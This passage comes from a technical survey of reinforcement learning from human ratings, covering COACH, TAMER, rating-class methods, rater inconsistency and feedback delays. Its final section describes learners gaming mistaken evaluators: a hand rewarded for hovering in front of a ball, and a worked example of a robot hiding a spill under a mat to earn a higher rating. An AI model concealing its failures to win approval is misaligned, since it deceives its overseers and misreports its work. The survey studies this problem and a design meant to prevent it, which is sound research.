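|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | 9.8 | 24 |
| Middling | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
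| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings after bad walks differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups. The step and the goal were the same in all three groups, so a rule based only on the step and the goal can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that ratings depend on what the evaluator believes about the learner's habits. However, people's ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation above 20 in every group, and the mean after bad walks was only slightly positive.

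The middle row is a problem for the advantage rule. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour is neither improving nor getting worse, so under that rule its rating should be about zero, but people clearly criticised it.

The raters may have been mixing two standards, improvement on the dog's past and closeness to the best route, which they had all seen. A dog that repeats a middling walk has not improved, so it would only be criticized for its detour. For a dog that used to walk through the green, the improvement would outweigh that criticism. But if raters mixed these standards, they should also have been harshest on the dog that used to be good, because it has become worse and is taking a detour. Its mean rating was milder than that of the dog that was always middling, although the difference was not significant.

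The script suggests another explanation. People who had already criticised the detour twice saw the dog take it again, and may have been punishing its failure to respond. Those who had scolded a bad dog saw it change its route, as if the scolding had worked. If so, a rating depends on the evaluator's earlier ratings as well as the learner's policy, and the study can't separate these two influences.

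Later summaries tend to leave out the middle row. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the study for the claim that trainers reward improvement "rather than absolute performance". The ratings after bad walks support the part about improvement, but the criticism of the unchanged dog suggests absolute performance also affected the ratings.

More recent data from longer training sessions suggest the same thing. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) analysed ratings from 50 people who each trained learners in three video games for five or ten minutes per game. People often gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different times. Ji and Chen think that people first reward a learner for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal. Their plots show that the ratings vary, but not that they change in this way, so inattention could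 explain some of the variation.

To account for shifting standards, Ji and Chen compare only ratings given within the same five seconds. If a person's standard changes slowly, it is nearly the same for both ratings and largely cancels out. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method worked better than predicting the raw numbers in all three games. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game. Performance dropped when they removed the five-second limit, which suggests that people are more consistent over a few seconds than over a whole session.

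### Replacing the critic with a person

If ratings are advantages, a learner can use them without first working out the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea.

An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The *actor* is the policy, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers $\theta$. The *critic* estimates the value of each state, and after every action it computes

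$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s$ is the old state and $s'$ is the new one. A positive $\delta$ means that things went better than usual, so the algorithm makes that action more likely. With an accurate critic, the average of $\delta$ for an action is exactly its advantage. An evaluator whose ratings are advantages therefore does the critic's job, and the learner needs neither a critic nor a reward function.

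In its simplest form, COACH repeats three steps:

1. In state $s$, choose an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Read the evaluator's rating $f$.
3. Change the policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi$ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Praise moves the policy in that direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence counts as zero, so it changes nothing. Dividing by $\pi(a \mid s)$ corrects for the learner trying some actions more often than others.

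Suppose the robot takes C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each. If the goal is the kitchen, B's advantage is +1.7. If the robot keeps one adjustable preference for each corridor and $\alpha = 0.1$, a rating of +1.7 raises the probability of B from 5% to about 6.7%. The probability of A also rises slightly, because C's probability falls by more than B's rises. Later, when the robot takes A 90% of the time, B's rating is −1.7 and the same formula makes B less likely, so the early praise doesn't leave the robot stuck with B.

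COACH doesn't need the evaluator to get the baseline right. Suppose she adds the same amount $v$ to her rating of every action in a state. The average change this causes is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, v = v\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. At the fork, she could compare B with A, with C or with the best corridor, and COACH would still move the right way on average, provided she used the same baseline for all three. So the dog trainers' harshness towards middling behaviour need not be fatal to the algorithm. It does make learning slower. A learner whose evaluator criticises everything moves away from whatever it has just done, including correct actions, and needs many ratings before the average effect shows.

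MacGlashan and colleagues show that with suitable ratings COACH converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve.

A physical robot makes decisions much faster than a person can rate them. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, and a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds takes between 6 and 24 actions in that time. The real-time version of COACH therefore applies each rating to the action from $d$ steps earlier, and also to the actions before it. It does this with an *eligibility trace* $e$, a fading record of recent actions:

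$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})}{\pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e.$$

A value of $\lambda$ near 1 makes the record fade slowly, so one rating can reward a long stretch of behaviour. With $\lambda = 0$, a rating affects only a single action.

### COACH against TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared COACH with two other algorithms in a simulated grid. One was TAMER, and the other was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adds up future rewards. They ran each algorithm 99 times with each kind of rating:

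| Ratings | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards, mostly at the goal | Learned well | Could fail | Poor with $\lambda = 0$, reasonable with $\lambda = 0.9$ |
| Praise for each correct action | Failed by collecting praise in loops | Learned well | Learned well, slightly behind TAMER |
| Exact advantages | Very slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Learned best |

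Each algorithm did best with the kind of rating its designers had assumed, but COACH handled the other kinds better than the other algorithms did. The simulated evaluator in the last row calculated advantages from the learner's exact policy, which no person could do.

The researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, using a game controller that sent ratings of +1, +4 or −1. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. Three were simple, such as following the ball or backing away from it. The other two combined simpler skills. In one, the robot travelled back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. In the other, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single +4. The trace for that rating had $\lambda = 0.9999$, so actions from two minutes earlier still received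 about 70% of full weight.

COACH learned all five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two combined ones. It tended to forget what it had learned and had no way to apply a rating to a long stretch of past behaviour.

To show how the forgetting happens, the researchers gave TAMER a task in which praise for a correct action made it unlearn that action. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The researchers first taught it to stay still with many rapid rewards, which TAMER added together into one large rating. They then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the researchers gave it one ordinary reward for this, it drove forward.

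TAMER treats each rating as a measurement of how good the action is. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 4 for driving forward, and the evaluator then gives staying a 1. The rating is 4 points below the prediction. If TAMER corrects half the error, its prediction for staying falls to 3, which is lower than its prediction for driving forward. COACH makes an action more likely after any praise, even a rating of 1. This difference matters because an evaluator whose praise fades as the learner improves will give weak praise for well-learned actions.

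The trainer in the TurtleBot trials was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used fading and graded praise. The trials show that COACH can use such ratings on a real robot, but not how it would do with an ordinary owner. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write that it remains unclear how COACH compares with later versions of TAMER.

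Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended the method to a neural network that learns from raw images. Two of the authors trained this version, Deep COACH, to find a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in Minecraft. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 ratings, while the original COACH failed to learn either reliably. The trainers gave fewer ratings as the learner improved, as diminishing returns predicts, but they knew the theory, so this is weak evidence of how other people rate.

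Deep COACH stores each rating with up to ten preceding steps and reuses it many times to learn more from it. This is risky when ratings depend on the policy. At the fork, the robot could store a "good" for B while it usually takes C. Once it usually takes A, the evaluator would call B "bad", but the robot could still be learning from the old "good". The algorithm corrects for changes in how likely the learner is to take each action, but not for changes in what the evaluator would say. Arumugam and colleagues report that replaying old experience sometimes caused temporary lapses in the patrol task. They describe this as ordinary forgetting, though outdated ratings could have contributed.

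### When the ratings are something else

A designer can't know in advance whether a trainer will rate improvement, mark actions right or wrong, or score immediate results. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH under each kind of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They conclude that COACH should work when trainers rate improvement (the "advantage") but can settle on a worse policy with the other two kinds, because it ignores the discount factor.

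In one example, a learner can go left for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right for an immediate 10. Going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. If the evaluator gives these rewards as ratings, COACH acts as though $\gamma$ were 1 and goes left every time. With $\gamma = 0.5$, going left is worth only 9, compared with 10 for going right.

Their variant, *episodic COACH* or E-COACH, multiplies each change to the policy by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the attempt began. It also keeps every action of the attempt in the trace at full weight:

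$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \gamma^t f e.$$

Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of rating. If the ratings are immediate rewards, the trace credits each action with the discounted total of the rewards that followed, which is an estimate of its action value. If the ratings are advantages, each action is again credited with later ratings, but these average zero, so only the action's own advantage remains. If the ratings are 1 for matching the target policy and 0 otherwise, the learner gets the highest total by matching it at every step, because it loses a point with each mismatch.

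The argument for right-or-wrong ratings assumes that the ratings never stop, but many tasks end when the learner succeeds, and the ratings end with them. On the garden path, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and ratings of 1 for correct moves and 0 for wrong ones, walking the loop forever is worth about twice as much as going straight home. E-COACH therefore needs the same fix that Knox and Stone used, which is to let the task continue after the learner reaches the goal.

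In a simulation on a grid of 100 tiles, E-COACH did well with all three kinds of rating. So did Q-learning, which had done badly with two of them in the test by MacGlashan and colleagues. The harm from a wrong assumption evidently depends on details of the task and the ratings, and neither simulation is a reliable guide to how the algorithms would rank if people gave the ratings.

### "Good" for corridor B

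COACH makes B more likely after a "good" but draws no conclusion about which room the evaluator wants. A robot that uses Bayes' rule can get more from the same word. Suppose she says "good" when a corridor is an improvement on the robot's usual one and "bad" when it is worse, and makes a mistake 10% of the time. The robot begins with equal belief in the kitchen and the laboratory:

| Usual corridor | Chance of "good" for B if she wants the kitchen | Chance of "good" for B if she wants the laboratory | What the robot concludes |
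|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | Kitchen, with belief 0.9 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | Laboratory, with belief 0.9 |

When the robot assumed that she marked corridors right or wrong, or scored them by how close they were to the best, praise for B left its belief at 0.5. Under the improvement rule, one "good" is enough to send a robot that usually takes C down corridor A, even if it has never tried A. A robot running COACH would have to try A and receive her rating of it first.

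The rule is also safer than the right-or-wrong rule if there is a storeroom that B reaches fastest. For a robot that usually takes C, B is a better way to reach both the storeroom and the kitchen. If the robot starts with equal belief in all three rooms, a "good" for taking B raises its belief in the storeroom and the kitchen to 0.47 each and lowers its belief in the laboratory to 0.05. The right-or-wrong rule had raised its belief in the storeroom to 0.82.

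But the conclusion depends on the baseline. Suppose the evaluator wants the kitchen and thinks the robot usually takes C, while the robot assumes she is comparing B with A. Her "good" makes it 90% sure that she wants the laboratory, and a second "good" for B makes it almost 99% sure. It will then take C, which is the slowest way to the kitchen. More ratings don't correct the mistake, because the robot misreads each one in the same way.

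The robot could assign a probability to each baseline she might be using. If it assigns 80% to her comparing B with C and 20% to her comparing B with A, one "good" raises its probability for the kitchen to 0.74. If it assigns 50% to each, the rating does not change that probability.

### Does she know what the learner usually does?

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner and read its policy to rate an exact advantage. In practice, she estimates the policy from what she sees. In their dog study, they avoided this problem by telling participants how good the dog was and showing them examples. In the studies by Ho and colleagues, people judged a dog's current ability well after watching it, but the task was only a short walk on nine tiles. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can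 tell if their feedback improved the policy.

Some learners' behaviour does not reveal their actual policy. Deep COACH always takes its most likely action, so that the trainer sees steady behaviour. It also keeps its probabilities close together, so that a few ratings are enough to change what it does. A robot built this way might give A a probability of 36% and B and C 32% each. The evaluator would see it take A every time and reasonably conclude that its policy strongly favoured A. On the way to the kitchen, B has an advantage of about −0.1 over the robot's actual policy, but she would score it −2 because she would be comparing it with A.

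The learner can also mislead the evaluator through what it communicates. In *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025), Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni point out that a robot's confusing responses can give a person false beliefs about what it knows and how it learns. They propose a learner that models what its teacher believes about it. Their follow-up, *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), uses such a model to choose statements that correct the teacher's mistakes.

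A teacher's picture of the learner can also become outdated while she is away, which Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) call *teacher-model drift* in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. In their example, a family teaches a robot to set the table. One person teaches it about cutlery on Monday, another corrects where it puts the mug on Thursday, and the first then returns and teaches it about the mug again.

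In one simulation, teachers taught a learner a reward function by choosing pairs of examples and saying which was better. A teacher who always knew what the learner believed needed about 0.8 rounds for each number in the reward function. Four teachers who took turns without knowing what the others had taught needed about 1.1. When the learner began each turn with a statement chosen to correct that teacher's idea of what it believed, they needed about 0.95.

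Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons were hidden. In one condition, the robot began each of the person's rounds by showing two table settings and marking the one it believed was better. It chose the settings to reveal what the person had missed. Its final estimate of the goal was more accurate than when it showed nothing, and more accurate than when it summarised its beliefs. Both effects were small, with standardised differences of 0.30 and 0.24. In the person's own rounds, showing the two settings helped significantly more than showing nothing, but not significantly more than the summary.

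These teachers compared examples instead of rating them, which limits the harm from drift. "The mug goes behind the plate" is true whether or not the robot already knows it, so a teacher with an outdated picture of the robot only wastes a lesson. But an outdated picture can reverse the meaning of an improvement rating. If someone else teaches the robot to take A while the evaluator is away, she will still be comparing B with C when she says "good", and the robot will again infer the wrong room.

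The robot could reduce this risk by showing her its usual corridor before trying corridor B. If she then said "good" to B, the robot would have a better idea of what she was comparing B with, provided she was judging improvement at all.

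## What a number on a rating scale measures and which behaviour it refers to

If the evaluator gives a 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the robot has to decide what the 4 measures and which of its recent actions she meant, even if it already knows whether she is judging return, regret or improvement.

### Amount, order and confidence

A learner can read a number as an amount, so a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2. It can use only the order, so a 4 is better than a 2 by an unknown margin. Or it can treat the number as the evaluator's confidence that the action was right, so a 9 means she is nearly certain and a 5 means she can't tell.

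Suppose the robot has tried each corridor three times and received these ratings:

| Corridor | Ratings | Amount: average | Order: middle rating | Confidence: probability that the corridor is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.93 |
| B | 8, 8, 4 | 6.7 | 8 | 0.91 |
| C | 10, 4, 4 | 6.0 | 4 | 0.98 |

In the last column, a 7 means a 70% chance that the corridor is right, a 10 means a 99% chance, and Bayes' rule combines the three ratings. Each way of reading the ratings favours a different corridor. C comes out ahead when they are read as confidence because one near-certain "right" outweighs two mild doubts.

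TAMER and COACH both treat ratings as amounts, because the size of a rating affects how much they adjust. However, Knox and Stone point out that TAMER behaves as the trainer wants as long as its predictions rank the actions correctly.

People may not space their numbers evenly. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, note that the step from 3 to 5 may feel different from the step from 5 to 7. Their method, STEADY, turns numbers into degrees of confidence. It splits a person's first 20 ratings at their average into a positive and a negative group, then adds each new rating to whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. A rating counts for more if it lies on the side of its group farther from the other group.

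To test this, they had 45 online workers use a scale from 0 to 10 to rate clips of a robot arm pressing a button, while another 45 answered only "good" or "bad". They then trained a TAMER learner on each person's ratings. On a scale from −50 to 14, learners that used STEADY averaged 4.2 points higher than those trained on "good" and "bad", and 5.1 points higher than those trained on the raw numbers minus 5. Converting the numbers to "good" and "bad" at a simple threshold did not produce this gain, so the size of a number seems to contain useful information.

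In STEADY, "confidence" means how clearly a rating belongs to its group. The researchers didn't ask people how sure they were, so a 10 could just as well have meant an excellent move.

### Sorting clips into classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use classes such as "bad", "fair" and "good" instead of numbers. Their method has six steps:

1. An evaluator watches short clips of behaviour and puts each one into a class.
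2. A neural network predicts a reward for every step, and the learner adds these up to get each clip's predicted return.
3. The learner rescales the returns so that the lowest in the batch is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. It sorts the clips by rescaled return and sets the class boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the evaluator put there.
5. It calculates the probability that clip $\sigma$ belongs to class $i$:

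$$Q_\sigma(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_i)(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_j)(\tilde R(\sigma)-B_{j+1})}}.$$

6. It adjusts the network to reduce the loss $-\sum_\sigma \ln Q_\sigma(c_\sigma)$, where $c_\sigma$ is the class the evaluator chose, and returns to step 2.

Here $\tilde R$ is the rescaled return, $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the borders of class $i$, and $k$ sets how sharply the borders separate the classes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the predicted rewards.

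Suppose five clips have predicted returns of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, which become 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 after rescaling. If the evaluator rated two clips "bad", two "fair" and one "good", the boundaries fall at 0.2 and 0.8. With $k = 30$, the third clip has a 0.92 probability of being rated "fair". If she rated it "good", the loss is large, and training raises the rewards the network predicts for the steps in that clip.

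The method assumes that people judge behaviour by its return and not, for instance, by its regret. It also assumes that their boundaries between ratings stay fixed, so that behaviour they call "good" on Monday is still "good" on Thursday.

Finally, it assumes that the batch is representative. If the last clip had a return of 100 instead of 12, rescaling would put the other four clips below 0.07. The third clip's probability of being "fair" would then fall from 0.92 to 0.54, although neither the clip nor the evaluator's standard had changed.

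White and colleagues first tested their method with simulated ratings, which they made by dividing the range of true returns into equal classes. They measured it against a method that learns from comparisons. For a simulated walking robot, more classes gave better results, and ratings worked better than comparisons when there were five or six. For a four-legged robot, ratings worked better with two or three classes, but adding more made performance worse. One author also rated clips of a simulated cheetah using two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, although there were only three runs of each.

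They then had 20 people teach the cheetah to run, a swimmer to swim or a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons. Participants gave about 14.0 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons, and found ratings less demanding. The cheetah performed about as well with ratings as with comparisons, and the swimmer performed somewhat better with ratings. White and colleagues also report a clear advantage for ratings among the three best participants in each of those two tasks, but this is weak evidence because they picked those participants after seeing the results.

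The study supports ratings as a quick way to teach. But these 20 people used only two classes, so it didn't test whether people can keep the boundaries between several classes consistent.

### Tuning the method and avoiding low-rated behaviour

Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for better settings using simulated ratings. They found that $k = 1$ was best in four of six cases, though this is work in progress with few runs per setting. At $k = 1$, the third clip in the example has only a 0.39 probability of being "fair", so the learner treats ratings as very noisy even when, as here, they contain no errors.

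Making the simulated rater stricter or more lenient also changed how well the cheetah ran, and the best level of strictness was different with two rating classes and with six. So a rater's strictness can affect learning even if she is perfectly consistent. But replacing the network's activation function, which has nothing to do with how people rate, raised the cheetah's score with two classes from 130 to almost 300. A better score is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has the right rating rule.

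In White and colleagues' method, a low rating affects only the predicted rewards. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also pushes the policy away from the behaviour in clips rated below the highest class. The push has a weight of 1 for the lowest class and about half as much for each class above it.

In six simulated tasks with three to six classes, this raised the average score in 22 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain, 226% for the four-legged robot with five classes, is probably an error in the table, because the score and its standard error are identical to those of the walking robot with four classes. Both losses came with three classes.

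The halving weights turn the order of the ratings into amounts that the designers chose. With these weights, the learner will also avoid behaviour that the evaluator called "good" if the scale includes "very good". That could be harmful if she meant the behaviour was fine.

### Using only the order of the classes

The method that Kharyal and colleagues published in January 2026, called R4, doesn't need boundaries. It takes one clip from each of the $n$ classes, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the difference between each clip's rank and its class:

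$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (\text{rank}_i - c_i)^2.$$

If the clips belong to classes 0, 1 and 2 and the network swaps the lowest two, the loss is $(1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67$. Ordinary ranks change only when two clips swap places, so the loss stays the same while the network's predictions move closer to the correct order. R4 therefore uses an approximate ranking that changes smoothly.

The evaluator can add or merge classes during training, and clips in the same class can have very different returns. White and colleagues' loss instead pulls the returns of all clips in a class together, which can rule out the evaluator's true reward function.

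Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4 avoids this problem if ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the true reward function. The reward functions with the lowest loss are then exactly those that keep the classes in order. These include the true reward function, but there may be many others. As with error-free comparisons judged by return, the order alone doesn't determine which gambles are worth taking.

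They also analysed ratings with random errors. The loss is then lowest when a clip's predicted rank equals its average rating, so the predicted order is correct if better clips get higher ratings on average. But an average depends on the spacing between classes, so the amount reading applies again when ratings are noisy. In the corridor table, A has the highest average even though B has the highest middle rating.

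With simulated ratings, R4 beat White and colleagues' method in all three tasks where both learned from a fixed set of clips. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with that method and three algorithms that learn from comparisons in six other tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all of them in three tasks and reached a significantly higher final score in four.

Eight people also rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. They could choose their own scales, and used between 4 and 12 classes. The researchers trained separate learners on each person's ratings:

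| Average final score | R4 | White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | −28 | −45 |
| Hopping | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that R4 works better with scales people choose for themselves. But the instructions had already ranked kinds of behaviour from worst to best, so participants had help with the information R4 uses. Participants also often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign of preferences that the task's own reward function misses, but participants could also have been rating inconsistently.

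### Strict raters, lenient raters and drift

In their button-pressing study, Yu and colleagues measured inconsistency directly. Each person rated 100 three-second clips, then rated the same 100 again without being told they were repeats.

| | "Good" or "bad" | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating for the same clip | 76% | 25% |
| Ratings within one point | | 58% |
| Ratings within two points | | 78% |
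| People whose ratings changed significantly in the second half | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Share of other raters from whom a person differed significantly | 58% | 84% |

Numerical ratings look as consistent as ratings of "good" and "bad" if numbers within two points of each other count as agreeing. This test is lenient, since random numbers from 0 to 10 would agree 40% of the time. But random choices between "good" and "bad" would also agree half the time.

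The average rating rose noticeably for 48 of the 90 people and fell noticeably for 26. The study took about half an hour and the robot behaved identically in both halves, so a change in the robot's behaviour can't explain these shifts. Metz and colleagues suggest treating the evaluator's knowledge and tiredness as part of the state that her feedback depends on.

Over longer periods, it is hard to separate drift from noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically 23 days apart. The scores had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confident that the change wasn't noise. The average score rose by 0.44, which was not statistically significant. Despite the paper's title, these results are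 better evidence that people are inconsistent than that their standards drift in one direction.

AI models that replace human raters can also rate inconsistently. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which gets its ratings from AI models that can interpret images, found that a model could give identical clips different ratings. Its ratings matched success or failure about 90% of the time in one task but only 65% in another. In the second task, ratings were more consistent with three rating classes than with two or four.

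A difference between raters can also look like a change in the learner. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 recordings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. From May, the stricter reviewer scored about half of each batch, which would lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. That was enough to hide most of the improvement, which was 0.53 standard deviations after adjusting for who was scoring.

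A learner can make a similar adjustment by giving each rater her own boundaries, which in the class rule from Baur and colleagues would be the borders $b_k$.

Suppose two raters both want the robot in the kitchen. The strict rater's boundary for "good" is a return of −3, and the lenient rater's is −5. If the strict rater sees only corridor A and the lenient one only corridor B, each says "good" with probability 0.73. A learner that assumes both raters use the same boundaries would infer that A and B are equally good. If it were given each rater's boundaries, it could infer that A is better.

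The learner needs both raters to judge some of the same clips, or a random division of clips between them, to learn these boundaries. Calculating boundaries from each rater's own class counts isn't enough, because if one rater saw mostly bad driving and the other mostly good, the best of the bad clips would end up in the same class as the best of the good ones.

Separate boundaries for each rater can't correct for a rater who becomes stricter over time unless the boundaries can also move. If all raters become stricter together, the learner will seem to be getting worse. Asking them to rate an old clip again, as Zhang, Wang and Chen did with their research idea, would help reveal the change. Separate boundaries also can't reconcile raters who rank the same clips in opposite orders, because moving a boundary never changes the order.

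### Which action the rating is about

People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so when a learner acts quickly, it is unclear which action a rating refers to. In the version of Mountain Car that Knox and Stone used, the car acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has already taken another action by the time the trainer's rating arrives.

TAMER assumes that she meant a single action and spreads the rating over the recent ones according to how likely each is to be the one she meant. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. An action's share of the rating is the part of that interval it covers:

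| When the action took place | Part of the interval covered | Share of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | none | 0% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

TAMER compares the rating with a weighted average of its predictions for the recent actions the rating might refer to, then corrects each prediction in proportion to its weight. Some of the praise goes to actions the trainer didn't mean. Over many ratings, these errors should partly cancel out, as long as the same actions don't always occur together.

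Researchers haven't settled which delays to assume. Poole and Lee report that many use a flat distribution like the one above. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), a study of spoken feedback, uses a curve with a peak and a long tail. The distribution's shape may matter less than allowing for a delay at all. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that human feedback can make learning worse if the learner ignores the delay, but that a learner that allows for it can succeed even with the wrong distribution.

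If people rate a whole clip after it ends, their reaction time doesn't matter. But a rating of "bad" applies to every step in the clip, and the learner has to compare many clips to find out which steps were bad. Shorter clips leave fewer steps to choose between, but they can be too short to judge. Kharyal and colleagues found that 50 steps weren't enough to assess hopping, so they used clips of up to 200. They avoided much longer clips because these tend to make a reward function harder to learn.

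Clips also help when praise comes before the action. In 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal had people train a learner in a virtual kitchen. According to Yu and colleagues, the result showed that people's ratings correspond to future rewards as well as past actions. People could have been encouraging the learner to do something it hadn't yet done, or praising it for getting into a good position.

If people do praise actions in anticipation, TAMER will credit the praise to earlier actions instead. Knox, Stone and Breazeal state that it assumes feedback is about recent behaviour, so an action that hasn't happened yet gets no share of the rating. A learner could reserve some of each rating for its next action, but this would weaken the evidence about the actions it has already taken.

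Suppose the robot at the fork faces corridor A for a while, turns into B, and hears "good" 0.3 seconds later. Knox and Stone's interval assigns 25% of the praise to B and 75% to facing A. If the evaluator was slow to respond, she probably liked that the robot was facing A. But if she was encouraging it to continue down B, the robot has assigned most of her praise to the wrong corridor.

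## What the evaluator sees and believes

A robot can misinterpret a rating even when it has matched the rating to the right action, because the evaluator may be wrong about what the robot did. Every rating rule so far has assumed that she rates what happened, but she can only rate what she believes happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback, which rewarded the robot for hovering.

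Unlike Marklund and Van Roy's evaluator, who mistakenly expected a shortcut after a clip, these people were wrong about the clip itself.

If an evaluator judges by return, her rating depends on the *believed return*,

$$\hat G(o) = \sum_{\xi} b(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi),$$

where $o$ is what she observes and $b(\xi \mid o)$ is the probability she gives to behaviour $\xi$ having produced it. Any rule based on return can use $\hat G$ in place of $G$. When she sees everything and understands it, the two are equal.

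### A spill under the mat

Suppose the robot brings the evaluator coffee. She values a delivery at 10, each step at -1, and a spill on the floor at -8. The robot can walk carefully, which takes six steps, or hurry, which takes two steps but always causes a spill. If it hurries, it can use a third step to cover the spill with a mat. Laying mats on dry floors is part of its job, so when she sees a new mat, she thinks there is only a 10% chance of a spill under it.

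| What the robot does | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Walks carefully | 4 | 4 |
| Hurries and leaves the spill | 0 | 0 |
| Hurries and covers the spill | −1 | 6.2 |

The last figure is $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times (-1)$, because a hurried trip with a mat and no spill would be worth 7. Covering the spill gets the best rating even though it is the worst of the three options. A learner that treats her ratings as accurate will therefore hide spills instead of avoiding them. Careful walking would get the better rating only if she thought there was more than a 37.5% chance that a mat hid a spill.

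More ratings don't help. A different rating standard wouldn't either, because an evaluator who marks actions right or wrong, or rates improvement, would also usually approve of a delivery that looks fast and clean.

### A learner that serves her utility and not her ratings

Michael Cohen (2019), in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, described a learner that he thought would have no reason to lay the mat. Its design has seven parts:

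1. The learner acts, the world produces an observation, and the evaluator gives a rating. Both of them see all the actions, observations and ratings, but neither sees the state of the world directly.
2. The world could be any computable one with a countable number of states. Being unsure what kind of world this is therefore amounts to being unsure which state it started in.
3. The evaluator has a prior over starting states. The learner doesn't know this prior, but it gives some probability to every computable one.
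4. She updates her prior by Bayes' rule on what she sees, which gives her a belief about the states the world has passed through.
5. To produce a rating, she draws one history of states at random from this belief and reports its utility, meaning how much she values it.
6. The learner doesn't know her utility function either, and uses her ratings to work it out.
7. The learner chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over a fixed number of steps. This utility depends on the states the world really passes through.

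Parts 3 to 5 form a rating rule that includes the evaluator's beliefs. Part 7 distinguishes this learner from one that collects ratings. The evaluator sees everything the learner sees, so the learner can mislead her only where her prior is wrong, for example about what an action does.

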